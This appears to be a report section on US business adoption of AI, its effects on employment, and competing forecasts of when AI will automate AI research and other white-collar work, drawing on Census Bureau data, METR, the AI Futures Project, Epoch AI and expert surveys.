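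In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use, which matters more for longer trends. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains that the bureau had previously asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". About 12% of businesses with at least 250 employees said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Some of that jump must come from the wording. With the broader wording, the average for these large businesses reached 40.7% by October 2026, compared with 23.3% for businesses with one to four employees.

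Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms that use it understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people and count different things:

- According to St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. The figure uses Ramp's payment data, so it describes the businesses Ramp tracks.
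- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.
- Among 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports.
- In a survey of individuals from November 2025, about 41% used generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Some of them were presumably using it without their employer having adopted it.

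The Census Bureau's figure is the best guide to US businesses as a whole because its survey is nationally representative. But a firm can answer yes if one employee used a chatbot once in two weeks. In the bureau's working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

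### Agents and profit

A better sign of deep use is whether a firm has deployed agents at scale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

The numbers are much lower within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. This order fits the argument about digital and physical work. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online in 97 countries, and respondents may have understood "scaling" differently.

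Companies are using more agents, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings has not yet risen. It was 37%, the same as the year before, according to ITPro, a technology news site, which also mentions concerns about cost. Companies that had already profited from AI may have profited more, but this share doesn't measure that.

New technology is often unprofitable at first. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a study of tens of thousands of US manufacturers in which adopting AI initially lowered productivity by 1.3 percentage points on average, and productivity took about four years to recover. Firms have to reorganise work and retrain people before the investment becomes profitable. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect digital work to adjust faster, since an office can change its procedures in weeks, while a factory has to rebuild its production line.

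### Employment so far

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 66% of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, and 2% of firms reported a decrease in employment because of AI.

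Job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more of their functions and invested more in it, so cuts could become more common as firms use AI more. But this correlation may not be causal, because a firm already reorganising to save money might both buy more AI and employ fewer people.

These averages can also hide effects on young workers. When a firm leaves a graduate position empty, it dismisses nobody, and its managers may not think of the position as a job lost to AI. Nolan describes an Anthropic survey of nearly 11,000 people in which respondents were increasingly worried about entry-level jobs.

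In theory, AI could make employers either more or less willing to hire young workers. If AI brings beginners close to the standard of experienced colleagues, as in the customer service trial, beginners become better value. If AI instead does the simple tasks that employers used to give beginners, employers have less reason to hire them, and fewer people get the practice they need to become experts.

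Even a clear fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI might not be caused by AI. Software development is among the most exposed occupations, but a software company might also hire fewer graduates because it hired too many a few years earlier, borrowing has become more expensive, or it has moved jobs abroad. A researcher can rule out some of these causes by comparing young and older workers in the same occupation at the same firm. If borrowing costs had forced a general cutback, employment should fall in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because firms often stop hiring junior workers first in any downturn.

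### Slow adoption and missing capability

Most firms barely use AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean it can't do their work. Electric motors worked from the beginning, yet factories that simply replaced a steam engine with one gained little. The large gains came after owners had redesigned their buildings around the flow of work, which took decades.

AI adoption is incomplete even where there are few physical or legal obstacles. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people were using Claude for only 33%, according to a comparison cited by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga. The 94% may be too high, and the 33% leaves out use of other companies' models. But the gap is so wide that some of it probably comes from habit, cost and the time it takes to learn a new tool.

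Adoption can also be slow because the tools aren't good enough. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have yet to build a product that meaningfully raises most white-collar workers' productivity. We can't judge from adoption figures whether he is right, because a firm that found AI useless and a firm that never tried it both count as non-adopters.

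Tests on real work are more informative about capability. Even the best agent failed most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, with no regulator, cautious manager or outdated computer system in its way. Missing capability was therefore a large part of the problem, at least for that kind of work. For the digital tasks agents already do well, the delay depends more on employers, who have to give agents access to their records, decide who checks the results and accept responsibility for mistakes.

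## Whether automating AI research leads to automating other jobs

Employers' slowness to adopt AI would matter less if AI companies first automated their own research and then used it to build AI that could do everyone else's job. Many forecasters who study AI expect roughly this order. Others think AI will take over ordinary work first, or at about the same time, because a system that could replace researchers would need most of the abilities that other jobs require. If research is automated first, most workers might see little change until shortly before AI could do nearly all desk work; otherwise, they would see years of disruption before that point.

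### The argument that research comes first

The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies automate AI research early, because it is digital and much of it is easy to check.
2. The automated researchers make AI improve faster.
3. Faster progress soon produces AI that outperforms experts in other fields.
4. That AI takes over other desk work, and physical work follows once there are enough robots.

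The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, names two points on this path. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

In the project's latest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

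METR's review of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, and would be about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, then AI is making it about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the project's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways:

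| What they extrapolate | Predicted arrival of an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| How much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

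The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up later progress. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated futures to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

The methods give fairly similar results, but they rely heavily on the same company's data, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. METR's estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They say their modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change their main conclusions.

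In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but thinks an SAR has slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From AI research to other work

An SAR could be excellent at training language models and still know little about tax law. thezvi expects TED-AI to follow quickly anyway, because a company could use the SAR to build better AI, including a successor that understands chemistry even if the SAR doesn't. Anthropic's reason is that the skills needed for automated AI research would transfer to the rest of science, so the same system could start work on chemistry itself.

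Neither offers direct evidence for this step. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who had largely endorsed METR's findings, has since become less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, not whether such automation would lead to AI that can do everything else. People who expect a long delay between the two often think developers will lack data from other fields. Tadepalli finds it plausible that work without clear measures of success will be a bottleneck, but says he has not thought about it enough to take a firm position.

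A shortage of data could make some jobs, such as giving tax advice, hard to automate. An automated researcher could read every tax code in an afternoon, but it would also need examples of good advice or a way to score its own. Experts can provide some examples and scores, but audit results may take years to arrive. Human trainees learn the job from far fewer examples than today's models need, so a better learning method might make the shortage much less serious. An automated researcher might find such a method, but nobody knows how long that would take.

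The experiments on small models support neither extreme, since training on checked mathematics improved open-ended chat only up to a point.

Anthropic expects some delays to remain even after AI can build itself. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI. Anthropic thinks that robotics might improve soon after AI research is automated, but that the pace of change for most people would still depend on the slowest steps.

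Anthropic's essay also describes a future in which people still set research directions, but AI lets a company of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks current trends are likely to lead there. Knowledge work would then change enormously before any AI system could replace the researchers at an AI company. This is closer to the view that wide automation comes before the automation of AI research, or alongside it.

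Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI by the end of 2027 but thinks people will lose their jobs in stages. According to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, he expects displaced workers to move into other occupations at first, and physical jobs to last longer because companies need time to build enough robots. This is Lin's personal forecast, not Anthropic's position. The 2027 date in the headline is when he expects the AI to arrive, and permanent unemployment would come later.

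### The argument that ordinary work comes first

In their 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research. They expect ordinary work to remain the main source of AI's economic value after that.

They estimate that formal R&D, public and private, has added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth since 1988. That is only roughly a fifth of the growth in labour productivity, which averaged about 1.9% a year. Most of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management, and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so automating ordinary work would be worth far more than automating R&D.

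One objection is that these figures miss much of R&D's value, because other companies benefit from it too. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain), a 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour.

This is a good argument about where most of the money is, but it doesn't show what AI will automate first. An AI company can only automate work that its models can do, and programming turned out to be well paid and easy to check. The company can also sell the better model that its research produces, so it captures more of the benefit than economy-wide R&D figures suggest.

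### How far AI researchers can replace chips

In Epoch AI's essay, Erdil and Barnett also argue that automated researchers would run short of computing power. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, faster than in the other software fields they compared. They take this as a sign that progress depends on experiments as well as ideas.

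How much this limits automated researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a common model that gives labour and chips equal weight, research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *L* is research labour and *K* is the supply of chips for experiments, both relative to today's level. Erdil and Barnett have no good estimate of σ for AI research, but they cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The table uses σ = 0.7, with σ = 1 for comparison, for a company whose supply of chips stays fixed.

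| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.7 | Research effort if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times today's | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| No limit | 5 times at most | No limit |

At 0.7, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research effort only about fivefold. The company would then need more chips, and AI could speed up their production only if it also worked in chip factories and the industries that supply them. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect wide automation to come before any lasting explosion in AI research.

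But AI research may be more flexible than manufacturing. A researcher can test an idea on a small model before using more chips, while a car maker can't replace half its assembly line with a thousand extra designers. Erdil and Barnett accept that σ could be 1 or higher in AI research. If so, a shortage of chips would not by itself stop the acceleration.

The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Erdil and Barnett wrote that AI coding tools had brought only marginal benefits to research, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic. But Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments probably helped cause Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is separate from that used for experiments.

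### Which researcher has to be replaced

Epoch AI's essay makes a third argument, that researchers need many abilities besides abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett judged that AI could do only six of 14 O\*NET tasks for medical scientists through reasoning with language, logic or mathematics alone. Of the five most important tasks, it could do only one this way. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required computer use, coordination or physical presence.

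They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated many routine jobs. This argument is persuasive for medicine, and it is a reason to doubt that skill at AI research would carry over quickly to the rest of science. It is less relevant to AI research itself, because an agent can do most of the experiments by typing commands, without a laboratory.

Agents still struggle with the abilities that AI researchers need, such as keeping a long project on course. In the NeurIPS test, they wrote all the code and then drew poor conclusions from the results. But an AI system with these abilities would still lack the hands, legal authority and local knowledge that many ordinary jobs require. So it might be able to replace an AI researcher before it could replace a plumber or a pharmacist.

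Erdil and Barnett expect the public to notice large-scale displacement of workers before AI brings explosive technological or economic progress. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market in July. AI may nevertheless have nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. So far, AI has affected AI research more than employment. This doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's prediction, because a doubling at one company is not explosive progress, and large job losses could still come first.

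### What explosive growth would require

An AI system that could do most jobs would not necessarily make the economy grow explosively. In an essay that Nolan describes, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming "10 times richer in 15 years" would require growth of 16.6% a year. At that rate, the world would be 100 times richer after 30 years.

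Moll lists five conditions for a growth explosion:

- automation spreads through the economy much faster than it has in the past;
- people keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap;
- there is enough demand to absorb all the new output;
- no major AI-related cyber incident destroys trust and investment;
- AI improves itself through automated research.

If AI made contracts almost free, for example, most people would not want a hundred times as many. They would spend the savings on other things, and growth would then depend on how quickly those things became cheaper. Automated AI research could help by producing AI that does more kinds of work, but it would directly meet only one of Moll's conditions.

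*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, shows how much AI's economic effects depend on the share of work it actually does. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth reaches 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

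The median US adult surveyed gave answers consistent with a third scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 8% and cuts cognitive employment by 4% by 2030. These scenarios assume certain AI abilities, so they can't show which jobs AI will learn first.

Lifland and colleagues think AI might be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Korinek and colleagues model how much of that work AI actually does, which is almost half by 2030. Both could come true if employers adopt AI slowly.

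### Where AI experts placed their own job

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts and academic collaborators ran their first survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. They asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) report the dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*: 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. Respondents expected AI research to take the longest of the jobs they were asked about.

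AI has since taken on a large part of AI researchers' work but is still far from doing a surgeon's physical work. The respondents may have known the difficulties of their own job better than those of surgery. But they were predicting when machines could do the whole job, which hasn't happened for either occupation. They could still be right that surgeons will be automated before AI researchers if the last part of AI research is very hard to automate, though progress so far gives little reason to expect that.

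The surveys also asked separately when machines would be able to do every task and every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey and compares them with those from 2022.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
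|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. Perhaps respondents took "occupation" to mean particular workers and everything they are responsible for, and "task" to mean something like a benchmark. Quoting only one of the dates leaves out a large part of what the experts said.

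### How the definition changes the date

Forecasts about automated research depend on wording in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo moved the date by which he sees a 50% chance of an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's newer forecasts put even a full AI researcher before mid-2028, so that date for the coder no longer represents its view.

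A company could pass this test and still want its engineers. Suppose AI alone would produce 60 units of software a month, the engineers alone would produce 50, and the two together would produce 200. The company would keep the AI if it had to choose, but in practice it would keep both. AI could likewise meet the project's current definition of an SAR while people are still useful, because the definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI.

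AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from 2025, defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It defined a superhuman AI researcher in the same way, using the best human researcher's job. These definitions require AI to match the best people at their own work, while the newer definition would allow AI to be worse at some of that work and make up for it elsewhere.

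Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first released model with that rating. That threshold is much looser than full automation, since it concerns how much AI helps the people who still do the research.

The forecasters have also changed their minds more than once. During 2025, three *AI 2027* authors moved their dates for a superhuman coder back, closer to the more cautious estimate from FutureSearch, a forecasting group that tracked the changes. Two of them moved their dates earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. According to Way Into AI, every author's forecast for AI that beats top human experts falls between September 2027 and September 2028, a narrow range given how much the group's dates have shifted in 18 months.

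The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later date for a similar kind of AI, one that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047.

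Matching a 90th-percentile professional is easier than matching the world's top experts, so the required skill level can't explain why the panel's date is about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's. The gap may be partly because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's review, and because a majority might take time to agree that AI had passed the test. But most of it probably reflects disagreement about how quickly AI will progress from software and research to every other desk job.
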